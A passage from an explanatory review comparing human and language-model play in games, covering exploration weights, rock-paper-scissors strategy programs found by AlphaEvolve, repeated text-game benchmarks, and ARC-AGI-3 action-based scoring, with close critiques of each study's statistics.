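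The title's claim that models "think too fast" rests partly on measurements inside Llama 3.1 70B, which processes text in successive layers. Pan and colleagues found that the internal feature that best tracked uncertainty was in layer 2 (a correlation of 0.73), the one that best tracked empowerment was in layer 72 (0.55), and the one that best predicted the choice was in layer 1. They suggest that the choice is already made before the model processes empowerment. But an early feature that predicts the choice doesn't show that the choice is final. When the researchers switched off the empowerment feature, choices guided by empowerment became less common, so the later layers evidently still had some influence.

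Comparing different models gives weaker evidence about the effect of thinking time than changing the amount of reasoning within one model, as Zhang and colleagues did. DeepSeek-R1 wrote much longer reasoning than GPT-4o and discovered more than twice as many elements, but the two also differ in training and design.

All the models in both studies date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The weights differed so much between models, and between settings of the same model, that they are a poor guide to newer systems.

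### Whether the weights describe individuals

Zhang and colleagues checked their method by simulating 100 players who followed the four-option formula exactly, for 300 rounds each. The fitted group mean for φ was 0.87, against a true value of 0.88, and the fitted spread between players was also close to its true value. This shows the method can recover group figures when the formula is right. The researchers don't report how closely each simulated player's fitted weight matched the true one, or whether fitting the two halves of a real person's games separately gives similar weights.

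People also varied widely around the group averages. In the two-machine task, w₂ had a mean of 0.14 and an estimated standard deviation of 0.14 across people. If the weights are normally distributed, about 16% of people, or 7 of the 45, have a negative w₂ and tend to avoid the less familiar machine.

In the four-option task, the standard deviation of φ was 0.85 across people and at most 0.31 across the games of any one model. This comparison has the same flaw as comparing 123 people with 116 rollouts in Bleeding Edge, because each model is a single player. φ varied far more between models than between games of the same model, with model averages ranging from −2.5 to −10.5.

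The weights w₁ and w₃ are also hard to estimate separately because both multiply V. Their combined effect is V × (w₁ + w₃/TU), so when TU is 2, a player with w₁ = 0.5 and w₃ = 0 makes exactly the same choices as one with w₁ = 0 and w₃ = 1. Telling these players apart requires choices made at different levels of total uncertainty, and someone who plays 20 short games makes few such choices when the two machines look close in value.

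The weight on relative uncertainty, w₂, has a firmer basis in the two-machine task, but its estimate depends heavily on how soon the player first tries the second machine. After the first round, the uncertainties are 10 and 3, so RU is about 7 in size. Once the player has tried both machines, RU can't exceed about 2.

A researcher could measure that directly, without assumptions about how people learn, as the share of games in which a player switches machines in round two. Over 20 games, luck gives this share a standard deviation of up to √(0.25/20) = 0.11. That is precise enough to distinguish a player who switches in 20% of games from one who switches in 80%, but not 50% from 60%. People's responses to uncertainty can persist from one testing day to another in tasks designed to measure them, so it would be worth having the same people play again on a second day.

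## Rock-paper-scissors: comparing programs fitted to human and model play

Gershman's formula for exploration has three weights, one for each influence he chose to measure, so it cannot measure a fourth influence on a player's choices. The task-sets that Sharma and colleagues wrote by hand for Bleeding Edge have the same limitation. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used a computer search to find the formula as well as the weights. They collected records of people and four language models playing rock-paper-scissors, and searched for a short program to predict each kind of player's next move.

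Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Against an opponent who moves at random, every strategy wins about a third of the rounds. A player can do reliably better only by finding a pattern in the opponent's moves.

### The same bots for people and models

The human games come from *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (Brockbank and Vul, 2024), in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. A full game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. A win was worth 3 points, a tie 0, and a loss −1. Most people played only one game. Players knew that the bot's strategy was fixed, but not what it was.

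Seven of the bots follow a rule 90% of the time. Four have simple rules, such as playing the move that beats their own last move, or copying the player's last move. Two choose according to whether they won, lost or tied the previous round, and the seventh also considers how it last changed its move. The other eight bots adapt to the player by counting patterns in the player's moves and playing whatever beats the move they predict.

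Wang and colleagues had each language model play 20 full games against every bot, which gave 90,000 choices per model. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B. The researchers disclose that they all worked for Google during the study.

People and models played against the same bots, but their tasks differed slightly. Before every choice, the models received a written record of all earlier rounds. People saw both moves and the result after each round, but apparently had to remember earlier rounds. Memory could therefore explain some of the difference in their results.

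Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, give the win rates of the 218 people who faced the seven rule-following bots:

| What the bot's move depends on | People's win rate |
|---|---|
| Its own or the player's last move (four bots) | 57.9% to 66.5% |
| Its last move and the last result (two bots) | 41.3% and 39.7% |
| The last result and its previous change of move (one bot) | 34.1% |

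Both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people overall, especially against the two bots in the middle row. GPT OSS 120B was near chance against those two bots, and its win rate fell as its games went on. Wang and colleagues suggest that it could not make good use of a long record. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the last bot.

Win rates were mostly lower against the adaptive bots. People and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of their rounds against the two hardest, so those bots were exploiting them. The other three models won slightly more than a third.

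The three stronger models won more often than people because they found patterns sooner, but people eventually reached similar win rates. For example, if a player wins 90% of rounds when they know a bot's rule and 33% when they guess, an average of 62% over a whole game corresponds to knowing the rule for about half the rounds. People's average win rate would rise gradually whether each person improved slowly or people discovered the rule suddenly at different times, so the average curve can't show which happened.

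### How AlphaEvolve searches for a program

The search used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and the best versions serve as material for further rewriting. It started from a template that gave each of the three moves an equal chance, and then repeated these steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives one program to improve, along with some earlier programs and their scores, and proposes changes to the code.
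2. The computer adjusts up to ten parameters in the new program to fit recorded games.
3. The computer scores the program on games that it did not use for fitting.

After each round of a game, the program takes in the player's move, the opponent's move and the points, updates its memory, and gives a probability for each of the player's possible next moves. The first part of its score is the *normalised likelihood*, which is 1 divided by the perplexity used in the chess studies, so higher is better. The starting template scores 1/3. The program eventually chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, so its predictions were about as uncertain as an even guess between two moves.

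The second part of the score rewards simplicity. *Halstead effort* estimates how hard code is to understand from its operators, such as + and =, and its operands, such as variables and numbers:

Effort = (n₁/2) × (N₂/n₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂)

Here N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of operators and operands, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of distinct operators and operands. The line "a = b + b" has two operators, both distinct, and three operands, two of them distinct. Its effort is 1 × 1.5 × 5 × 2 = 15. Changing it to "a = b + c × b" raises the effort to about 36. The formula measures the complexity of the code, which may differ from how complicated a psychologist would find the idea behind it.

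The search aims for accurate predictions and simple code at the same time, and these goals often conflict. Suppose it finds four programs:

| Program | Normalised likelihood | Halstead effort |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.480 | 9,000 |
| B | 0.477 | 5,000 |
| C | 0.476 | 3,000 |
| D | 0.472 | 1,000 |

None of these invented programs is both more accurate and simpler than another. Wang and colleagues choose the simplest program that scores within 0.005 of the best, so here they would choose C. With a tolerance of 0.01, they would choose D instead. The tolerance matters because D might describe the player quite differently.

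AlphaEvolve's most accurate programs predicted every kind of player better than a hand-written model from behavioural game theory, which the researchers had extended to keep separate values for each of the 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations of moves in the last two rounds. The programs predicted people and GPT OSS 120B about as well as a neural network did, and predicted the other three language models better. Neural networks are flexible but hard to interpret.

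The comparison gives good evidence that a program can be readable without predicting badly. It is weaker evidence about hand-written models in general, because it included only one that learns from experience.

### Predicting other players' moves

To see whether people and models played differently, Wang and colleagues tested each chosen program on the other players' games, after refitting its parameters to those games. If a program had parameters for learning speed and for repeating moves, refitting adjusted them to the new player. So if such a program, chosen for human play, still did badly on Gemini's games, the reason could not be only that Gemini learned faster or repeated its moves less often.

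The program fitted to human play predicted each model's moves less accurately than that model's own program did. The models' programs also predicted human moves less accurately than the human program did. These differences were all significant (p < 0.001). By contrast, the programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 predicted one another's moves well, coming within 0.017 of the best program.

The results for GPT OSS 120B show why such a test can be useful alongside scores. Against the two bots that react to the last result, the model and people both scored closer to chance than the stronger models did. But the program fitted to its play was poor at predicting the other players, including people.

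A program has some home advantage because the search fitted it to one kind of player. Running the search separately on two halves of the human games would measure this advantage. If each half's program predicted the other half almost as well as that half's own program did, the gap between people and models would have to come from something other than home advantage. The small differences between the three stronger models already suggest that home advantage is modest.

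### Counting moves and counting transitions

All the chosen programs contain two ways of learning. They keep *action values*, which estimate how many points each move is worth, and an *opponent model*, which records what the opponent tends to play. The main difference that Wang and colleagues report is the size of the opponent model:

| Player | What the opponent model records | Size |
|---|---|---|
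| People | How often the opponent plays each move | 3 |
| GPT OSS 120B | How often the opponent plays each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often each move follows the opponent's previous move | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| GPT 5.1 | How often each move follows the opponent's previous two moves | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 |

The simplest bot follows a repeating cycle of rock, paper, scissors 90% of the time. Over a long game it plays each move a third of the time, so counting its moves doesn't help predict the next one. A player relying only on those counts would expect (3 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0.67 points per round from any choice.

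A table of transitions shows that paper usually follows rock. Suppose that the bot has just played rock, and that it divides the remaining 10% equally between its other two moves. It will then play paper with probability 0.9, and rock or scissors with probability 0.05 each. The best reply is scissors, with an expected result of

0.9 × 3 + 0.05 × (−1) + 0.05 × 0 = 2.65 points

GPT 5.1's larger table has no advantage against this bot, because the next move depends only on the last one. It could help against an opponent with a longer pattern, but it also needs more rounds to fill.

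The human program can still respond to the cycle, because its action values depend on the player's own last move and the opponent's recent moves. If scissors keeps winning after the bot has played rock, the value of scissors in that situation rises. The program can therefore learn to choose scissors there without explicitly predicting that the bot will play paper.

The human "count" is also more complex than the table shows. The program gives more weight to recent moves and uses the weighted count to select which action values apply. If all the weight were on the latest move, the count would record only what the opponent had just done. A player relying on a plain count of all past moves would win about a third of rounds against the cycling bot, but people won well over half against every bot with a simple rule.

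Another difference between the programs could explain why the stronger models learned sooner. After each round, the human program updates only the value of the move the player chose, while all four models' programs also update the values of the moves the player did not choose. This requires no guesswork in rock-paper-scissors, since anyone who sees the opponent play rock knows that paper would have won.

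If the two players' last moves define the situation, there are nine situations with three choices in each, or 27 action values. A player who learns only from chosen moves needs at least 27 rounds to update them all, while one who also learns from the other two moves could do it in nine. Learning from unchosen moves can't be the whole explanation, because GPT OSS 120B's program does it too. But that program keeps only three action values, one for each move regardless of the situation.

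### Bots that react to the last result

Wang and colleagues attribute the stronger models' higher win rates to their larger opponent models. This explanation is plausible for the cycling bot, but less so for the two bots against which the models' lead over people was especially clear. According to Cross and colleagues, one of these two bots repeats its move after a win. After a loss, it switches to the move that beats its last one, and after a tie, it switches to the move that loses to its last one.

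Suppose a player always expects the bot to switch moves as it usually does after a loss, even when the bot has just won or tied. After the bot loses, the player predicts its move correctly 90% of the time and wins again. After the bot wins, it usually repeats its move and beats the player again, and after a tie its usual move leads to another tie. Each result therefore repeats 90% of the time. If the other two results are equally likely in the remaining 10%, all three are equally common over a long game, and the player wins only a third of rounds, no better than by guessing.

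To predict this bot, a player has to consider the last result, which depends on both players' moves. The opponent models in the Gemini and GPT 5.1 programs record only the opponent's moves. A table that gives more weight to recent rounds might follow some of the streaks, but it would still not include the result. The programs' action values include both players' last moves, so they more likely explain the models' success against these bots. The ability to learn from unchosen moves may matter more here than a larger opponent model.

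The researchers could test this by removing one part of a program at a time and letting each version play full games against the bots. They ran a weaker test, feeding recorded games into each program and having it choose a move for every round. The programs' win rates closely matched those of the real players. But each program started every round from the real player's history, so it did not have to discover the pattern through its own play.

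None of the programs accounts for an opponent who is also modelling the player. This is consistent with the players' generally poor results against the adaptive bots.

### Found and hand-written descriptions

An automatic search can find combinations of ideas that researchers had not written down in advance, and here it found programs that predicted the models' play better than a formula designed for people. The search still depends on existing ideas, because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs using what it had learned from published research, and the prompt asked for models of human behaviour. Hand-written features have the advantage that a task-set such as "deals damage when a weakened enemy is near" means the same thing for every player, whereas "opponent model" may refer to a slightly different calculation in each program the search finds.

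Wang and colleagues call their programs hypotheses about how players decide. To check whether the main ideas appeared only in the chosen programs, they had a language model summarise the other programs that closely fitted the play of people or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of these contained an opponent model, and nearly all learned action values. The check did not cover the size of the opponent model, so the main reported difference still rests on one chosen program per player.

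A quite different process can produce a pattern of results similar to people's. Cross and colleagues studied Hypothetical Minds, a language-model agent that follows a hand-designed procedure in which it proposes rules in words, such as "the opponent beats my last move", and keeps those that make correct predictions. Using GPT-4o, it won between 74% and 77% of rounds against three of the simple bots and struggled about as much as people did against the harder ones. It often failed against the bot that copies the player's last move, though people beat it easily.

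So people may learn values from experience, as in AlphaEvolve's program, or test explicit rules, as in Hypothetical Minds. Some may do both. Brockbank and Vul also asked people to describe their opponent's strategy after the game. If people who could state the rule had suddenly begun to win much earlier, that would be evidence that they tested explicit rules.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, measured how often a search recovers a known process. They used puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They created 148 wrong answers by changing correct programs, then searched for programs that gave the same answers. When the search could make up to three changes, it found a matching program for 99.3% of the answers, but it recovered the program that had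 produced the answer only about two-thirds of the time.

Automatic searches can also find programs that fit well for the wrong reasons, such as by using information the person did not yet have. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) adds a filter that rejects these programs. AlphaEvolve's template guards against such programs by supplying one round at a time. Kwon and colleagues also remove parameters that largely duplicate one another, which would matter if researchers wanted to use the fitted parameters as features of individual players.

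Wang and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody, because most people had played only one game. Their human program therefore describes the average person, not individuals, and they expect that expert players would use more sophisticated opponent models. The search may produce a program without a transition table even if some people track transitions, so the result does not show that people in general play without one.

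LeGris and colleagues analyzed individual answers and found programs for about half of people's errors. They then tested whether a classifier could use the programs to tell human errors from those of language models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored between 0.58 and 0.61 for Qwen3.5-27B, which solved 81% of the puzzles. It scored between 0.68 and 0.77 for GPT OSS 120B at lower levels of reasoning. At the medium level, GPT OSS 120B solved 51% of the puzzles, much closer to people's 60%. Its errors were thus less human-like than Qwen3.5-27B's even though its accuracy was closer to people's, but Qwen3.5-27B also made fewer errors for the classifier to learn from.

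The rock-paper-scissors results may not hold for newer models. Wang and colleagues collected their data in November and December 2025, and Google has since replaced the Gemini models they used. They note that in tests published in 2024, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 played a ten-round version no better than chance, and GPT-4 did worse than people. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) found a similar difference between models in another version of the game. GPT-5 earned more than the 172 human players did, and DeepSeek earned less.

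Newer or larger models do not always play better in such games. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), models played a game between a hider and a seeker. Against an opponent that modelled how other players learn, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored lower in both roles than the 3-billion-parameter version. The study also found that no single level of reasoning effort was best for GPT-5.4 against every opponent.

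## Unfamiliar games played repeatedly: who changes strategy

In rock-paper-scissors, players knew the rules and only had to work out how the bot chose its moves. In other studies, researchers hide the rules. Players see which actions they can take but have to find out what those actions do by playing the same game several times. Researchers can then measure whether players change strategy between attempts.

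### Twenty games with hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games in which common sense is often a poor guide. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps an office worker get promoted, but working hard does not. Players attempt each of the five hardest games ten times and each of the others five times. Ten games are the same on every attempt. The other ten keep the same rules but change the characters, objects or layout.

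Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. The researchers also tested language models in several *harnesses*, the software that gives a model memory, tools and a way to act. Each agent played every game in three runs and carried nothing over between runs.

Scores in the table are percentages of the best known or estimated score for each game. The five hardest games count three times as much as the rest. "Peak" is a player's best attempt. "Gain" is the average of the last two attempts minus the average of the first two, except in the hardest games, where it compares the last three with the first three.

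| Player | Peak | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Best five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory of earlier attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
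| All people | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |

The best five people had almost the same peak as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode. But the researchers picked the five people with the highest peaks in each game, while an agent's figure is the average peak of its three runs. Picking the best five of 25 runs by one agent would raise its figure too. Every agent except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode (34.0) beat the average person's peak of 43.6, so the finding that people reach higher peaks than agents applies only to the best people.

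The best five people and Astra had similar peak scores, but the people averaged 47.1 over all their attempts and Astra averaged 56.1. The people therefore had more weak attempts for each strong one. Part of this gap arises because the five were chosen by their peaks, which favours people with one outstanding attempt. Although people varied their play more, Astra improved more with practice than the best five did.

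The harness matters about as much as the model, so each result reflects both. GPT-5.6 Sol peaked at 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. GPT-5 Mini did worse in OpenCode than with no memory of earlier attempts (34.0 against 48.7).

### Repeated actions and recovery from setbacks

To compare behaviour, Li and colleagues used the ten games that stay the same, where a player can repeat a successful attempt exactly. They compared the list of actions in each attempt with the list from the same player's next attempt:

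similarity = 2M / (length of first list + length of second list)

M is the number of actions in stretches that appear in both lists in the same order. Suppose a player searches a room, takes a key, opens a door, goes north and takes some gold. On the next attempt, the player repeats everything except opening the door. Four actions match, so the similarity is 2 × 4 / (5 + 4) = 0.89.

The average was 0.54 for people (150 pairs of attempts) and 0.66 for agents (918 pairs). The researchers also looked at setbacks, or attempts that scored lower than the one before. People followed 13 of 39 setbacks (33%) with a new personal best, and agents 52 of 238 (22%). Li and colleagues suggest that people change strategy more often, while agents tend to repeat a reliable strategy even when a better one may exist.

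However, these figures leave out OpenCode and GPT-6 Astra, the agents whose peaks were close to those of the best people. The people included are the top three in each game, and their peaks averaged 79.1 across all 20 games. The agents included are Claude Opus 5 with six different ways of handling memory, and their peaks range from 50.7 to 66.1. Because these people were stronger players than these agents, the difference in repetition may come from skill.

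How to interpret repeated behavior also depends on what an agent remembers. One of the six agents remembers nothing from earlier attempts, so it starts each one with the same information and is likely to act in similar ways without having settled on a strategy. Another stores only its successful attempts.

The similarity measure depends on the order and number of actions. If a player does two equally long tasks in one attempt and reverses their order in the next, the similarity is only 0.5, even though the actions are the same. If a player's first attempt ends after ten actions, and the second repeats them and adds ten more, the similarity is 2 × 10 / (10 + 20) = 0.67. Players who keep getting further can therefore seem to vary their play more than they do.

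Luck explains some of the recoveries from setbacks. If a player's scores varied at random with no ties, attempt n would have a 1/n chance of being the best so far, whether or not it followed a setback. That chance averages 22% over the third and later attempts in these ten games, which matches the agents' recovery rate, and is 33% for the third attempt alone, which matches people's. If most of people's setbacks came on their second attempt, luck could explain the whole difference between people and agents. Ties would lower both figures, and are likely when an agent repeats its actions.

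Selecting people by their highest scores may also raise their recovery rate. Suppose 25 people all score 20 and then 10, and five of them discover the rule on the third attempt and score 60. Only 20% of the group recovered from the setback, but all of the top three did. If scores were purely random, selecting people this way would make no difference, because a high peak would be equally likely to come early or late.

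The sample is also small. Even if every setback were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between people and agents would run from about −4 to 27 percentage points. Several setbacks can come from the same player, so the real uncertainty is larger. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the comparison descriptive, not causal.

Payment may have encouraged people to experiment. The students earned extra for the highest scores, which made it worth risking a bad attempt for the chance of a very good one.

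In the records of individual games, some agents clearly stopped experimenting too early. In GemForge, players combine gems to make more valuable ones. After one failed combination, an agent wrote itself an instruction never to combine gems of the second or third tier, which ruled out many combinations it had not tried. People also stop testing. In Model Auditor, players try inputs on an unknown machine and then predict its outputs. Of the two people with the highest peaks, one made 40, 17, 17, 1 and 0 tests in successive attempts, and the other made 17, 40, 0, 0 and 0.

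Repeating an action is more clearly a mistake when the game has changed. In Poisoner, players serve dishes to a king and have to infer his tastes. The menu changes between attempts. In one run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its five attempts, although the king had rejected some of the dishes in that position. Claude Opus 5 worked out which properties the king wanted and looked for dishes with those properties on each new menu.

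Li and colleagues measured this ability to transfer a rule by comparing how fast agents improved when the details changed and when they stayed the same. Claude Opus 5 improved by 3.5 points per attempt when the details changed and 4.1 when they stayed the same. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 2.2 and 4.9. Li and colleagues did not run this comparison with people.

A fairer test of who changes strategy would include everyone who played, not only the top three, along with agents that had similar peak scores. It would also compare attempts that follow the same result, since changing strategy after a failure is different from changing it after a success.

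### Practice at three simpler games

*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* measures change in ordinary players as well as the best ones. Its 32 participants, who included master's and doctoral students, played 709 games in total. Each played one of three games at least 11 times and reported no recent experience with it.

In each game, a beginner is likely to choose a *greedy* move, which looks good at once but can be weak later:

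- **Four in a Row:** Players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. The greedy move extends the player's longest line or blocks the opponent's.
- **Othello6:** On a six-by-six board, players trap rows of enemy discs and flip them to their own colour. The greedy move flips the most discs.
- **CircleCat:** The player places walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge of the board. The greedy move puts a wall as close to the cat as possible.

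The researchers used a computer to estimate the value V of each legal move. They turned these values into shares P that add up to 1, each proportional to exp(V/τ), as in the board-game model of Collins and colleagues. *Greedy value difference* is the average of P(player's move) − P(greedy move). For example, if τ is 1 and the three legal moves have values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second move is the greedy one, a player who chooses the first scores 0.42 on this decision, and a player who chooses the second scores 0.

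*Greedy trap avoidance* is how often a player chooses a better move than the greedy one, counting only positions where some move is much better. People's median rose on both measures over their first ten games, though less steadily in CircleCat.

The researchers also defined features for each game and compared each person's first three games with their last three:

| Game | Feature | People who improved |
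|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row | Choosing the best column | 12 of 12 |
| | Finding the best move when it matters most | 11 of 12 |
| | Opening near the centre | 12 of 12 |
| Othello6 | Finding the best move when it matters most | 10 of 11 |
| | Having more legal moves than the opponent | 7 of 11 |
| CircleCat | Lengthening the cat's shortest way out | 9 of 9 |
| | Cutting off exits | 9 of 9 |
| | Shrinking the area the cat can reach | 8 of 9 |

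If practice had no effect, each person would have about an even chance of improving on a feature. All 12 people would then improve in only one of every 4,096 studies, but at least 7 of 11 would improve in 27% of studies. The evidence for change is therefore strong for most features and weak for legal moves in Othello6. Most features measure how good the moves were, so improvement on them suggests growing skill more than a change of style. Opening near the centre is the feature closest to a matter of style, but it is also good strategy.

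Win rates would have shown very little of this. Between people's first and last ten games, the median win rate rose from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row but stayed at 0% in Othello6 and 20% in CircleCat.

The study then tested four *self-evolving* agents, which store lessons from past games and use them in later ones. They played at least 75 rounds of each game, far more than most people did. Their play sometimes improved, but the gains were irregular and often disappeared. Almost all their win rates were 0% in both early and late rounds.

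One agent described a good strategy in its notes but did not follow it. Before its 50th game of CircleCat, it had written that it should close off exits shared by several escape routes. In that game, it waited until the cat was next to the edge, and lost. It lost the next game in much the same way. Its notes grew by 14% over the two games.

People look steadier than the agents partly because of how the results are graphed. The human line is the median of 9 to 12 people, which is smoother than one person's results, while each agent has its own line. The paper acknowledges that individual people also varied a lot. Counting how many agents improved would be a fairer comparison, but with only four agents per game, all four would improve by luck one time in 16.

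### Finding the rules about as fast as people

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about language models. They used existing records of 32 people who learned simple video games while a scanner measured their brain activity. The games show coloured squares on a grid, and players must find out what each colour does. Each person played six games of nine levels and had 60 seconds per level.

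The researchers gave eight models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families the same games as text. The models had no time limit but had to win a level twice in a row before moving on. To make the records comparable, the researchers removed any human play on a level after two wins in a row.

They first counted the steps each player needed for a first win on each level, then compared the spread of these counts with people's, using the earth mover's distance on a logarithmic scale:

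| Player | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Language models | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| EMPA, a program that already knows what kinds of rules are possible | 0.49 |
| Two programs trained by reinforcement learning | 3.07 and 3.22 |

If the logarithms are natural, 0.28 means the step counts differ by a factor of about 1.3, and 3.07 means a factor of about 22.

These distances cover only the levels a player won, since the others have no first win. People solved 75% of their levels, while the models solved between 11% and 65%. A model that solves only the easier levels could seem to learn at a human pace because the slow cases are missing. DeepSeek V4-Pro had the most human-like step counts but was not among the top three models for levels solved. DeepSeek V4-Flash solved the second most levels and had the least human-like counts. The main results also come from prompts that described this type of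 game and gave hints on discovering rules.

People and models differed more after the first win. On later wins at the same level, people took a median of 32 steps, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. The models' written reasoning shows that some repeated their first winning route step by step, even after describing a shorter one. Larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly did it.

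Botos and colleagues had the models read people's games one moment at a time and used the models' internal activity to predict the signals in those people's brain scans. In visual areas, the predictions correlated with the real signals at about 0.07 to 0.10 for the best language models and below 0.015 for the other programs. These results concern how models and brains represent the current state of the game, not who changes strategy, because the models did not play in this test and giving them only a tenth of the earlier observations made little difference. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B predicted brain activity best, but it was not the model whose play was most like people's.

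### Why the conclusions differ

Botos and colleagues compare language models with programs that need far more practice than people do. A model can be much closer to people than those programs are and still differ from people in important ways. Li and colleagues compare agents with the best human players, which is a much harder standard.

The studies also measure different stages of learning. Steps to a first win show how quickly a player finds something that works. Repeated actions and steps to later wins show whether the player then looks for something better. An agent could find a first win as fast as people do but be slower to improve on it. The smaller Qwen models fit this pattern, but the DeepSeek models mostly don't, so it isn't a general property of language models.

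Memory may also matter. The models in the brain-imaging study could read the whole record of their earlier play, while self-evolving agents often rely on lessons they have written for themselves. A wrong lesson can lead an agent to avoid a good option, as happened in GemForge. Li and colleagues compared six memory methods directly, with mixed results. Kimi K3 reached its highest peak with the full record (63.3), but Claude Opus 5 did better when a program rewrote its instructions after each attempt (66.1) than with the full record (60.9).

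### A score that counts actions

The ARC Prize Foundation builds a behavioural feature, the number of actions a player needs, into the score of its own test. It describes the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gives no instructions, so players must discover both the controls and the goal. If a person needs h actions for a level and an agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

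S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person scores (1/2)² = 25%. One that needs ten times as many would score 1%, but in practice the foundation stops an agent at five times the human number, where the score would be 4%. The printed formula allows a level score of up to 1.15² = 132%, but the limit is 115% in the accompanying text.

Ten people try each game, and h is roughly the median among those who complete the level. A game can be included even if only two of the ten complete all of it, so on some levels this baseline may describe a minority of the players.

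Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the total weight of the levels completed, so speed on the early levels can't make up for failing the later ones.

Players can still earn the same score by learning only part of a game or by learning all of it but using more actions than people do. In a five-level game, an agent that completes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. An agent that completes all five levels with 1.58 times as many actions as people scores (1/1.58)² ≈ 40%.

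Only actions in the game count toward the score, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes without lowering it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes this rule as a penalty on exploration, because every experimental action lowers the score. An action count can't show whether a player was testing ideas or carrying out a plan, or whether any exploration was directed or random.

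Scores have risen very quickly in 2026. The table combines the foundation's launch results, July figures from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and September results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
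| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised older parts of the conversation when it grew too long. The scores differ by a factor of almost five, but OpenAI titled its account *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so the two scores may not come from the same set of games. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

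ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

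Astra's near-perfect score doesn't mean it plays like a person. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. The scoring formula caps the credit for using few actions, so an agent that uses half as many actions as people can get the same score as one that uses about as many. A measure of human likeness would also have to count using unusually few actions as a difference.

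ARC Prize found that once the best models understood a game, they usually completed it in about as few actions as people do. It had expected models to go on needing more actions than people even when they could solve the games. Part of Astra's advantage may come from better records. It noted the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its unfinished plans in a compact shorthand, whereas the people in the baseline tests had no scratch pad.

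## Negotiation and partnership games: deals, promises and shared conventions

When players can make deals or help one another, each player's score depends partly on what the others agree to. A measure of cooperation can be as simple as how much time Bleeding Edge players spent near teammates. In games with messages or hints, researchers can also compare these with what players then do.

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then gave groups of language-model agents the same starting positions. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1. In the version with three colours, groups of people earned 59% of the largest possible gain from trade, and groups of GPT-4o agents earned 62%. The agents'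 cautious offers left much of the gain to the other side, and other agents usually accepted them. People's offers looked fairer but were refused more often.

A group's total gain doesn't show how the players split the benefit of a deal. Suppose a player who values blue chips at 20 cents each sells three of them to a player who values them at 90 cents each, and both value green chips at 50 cents each. If the price is two green chips, the seller gains 40 cents and the buyer gains $1.70. If the price is five green chips, the seller gains $1.90 and the buyer gains 20 cents. The group gains $2.10 either way, because the payment only moves value from the buyer to the seller.

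In this study, people traded only with people, and agents only with agents. The agents' high acceptance rate may therefore come from generous offers, undemanding partners, or both.

### A conquest game with private deals

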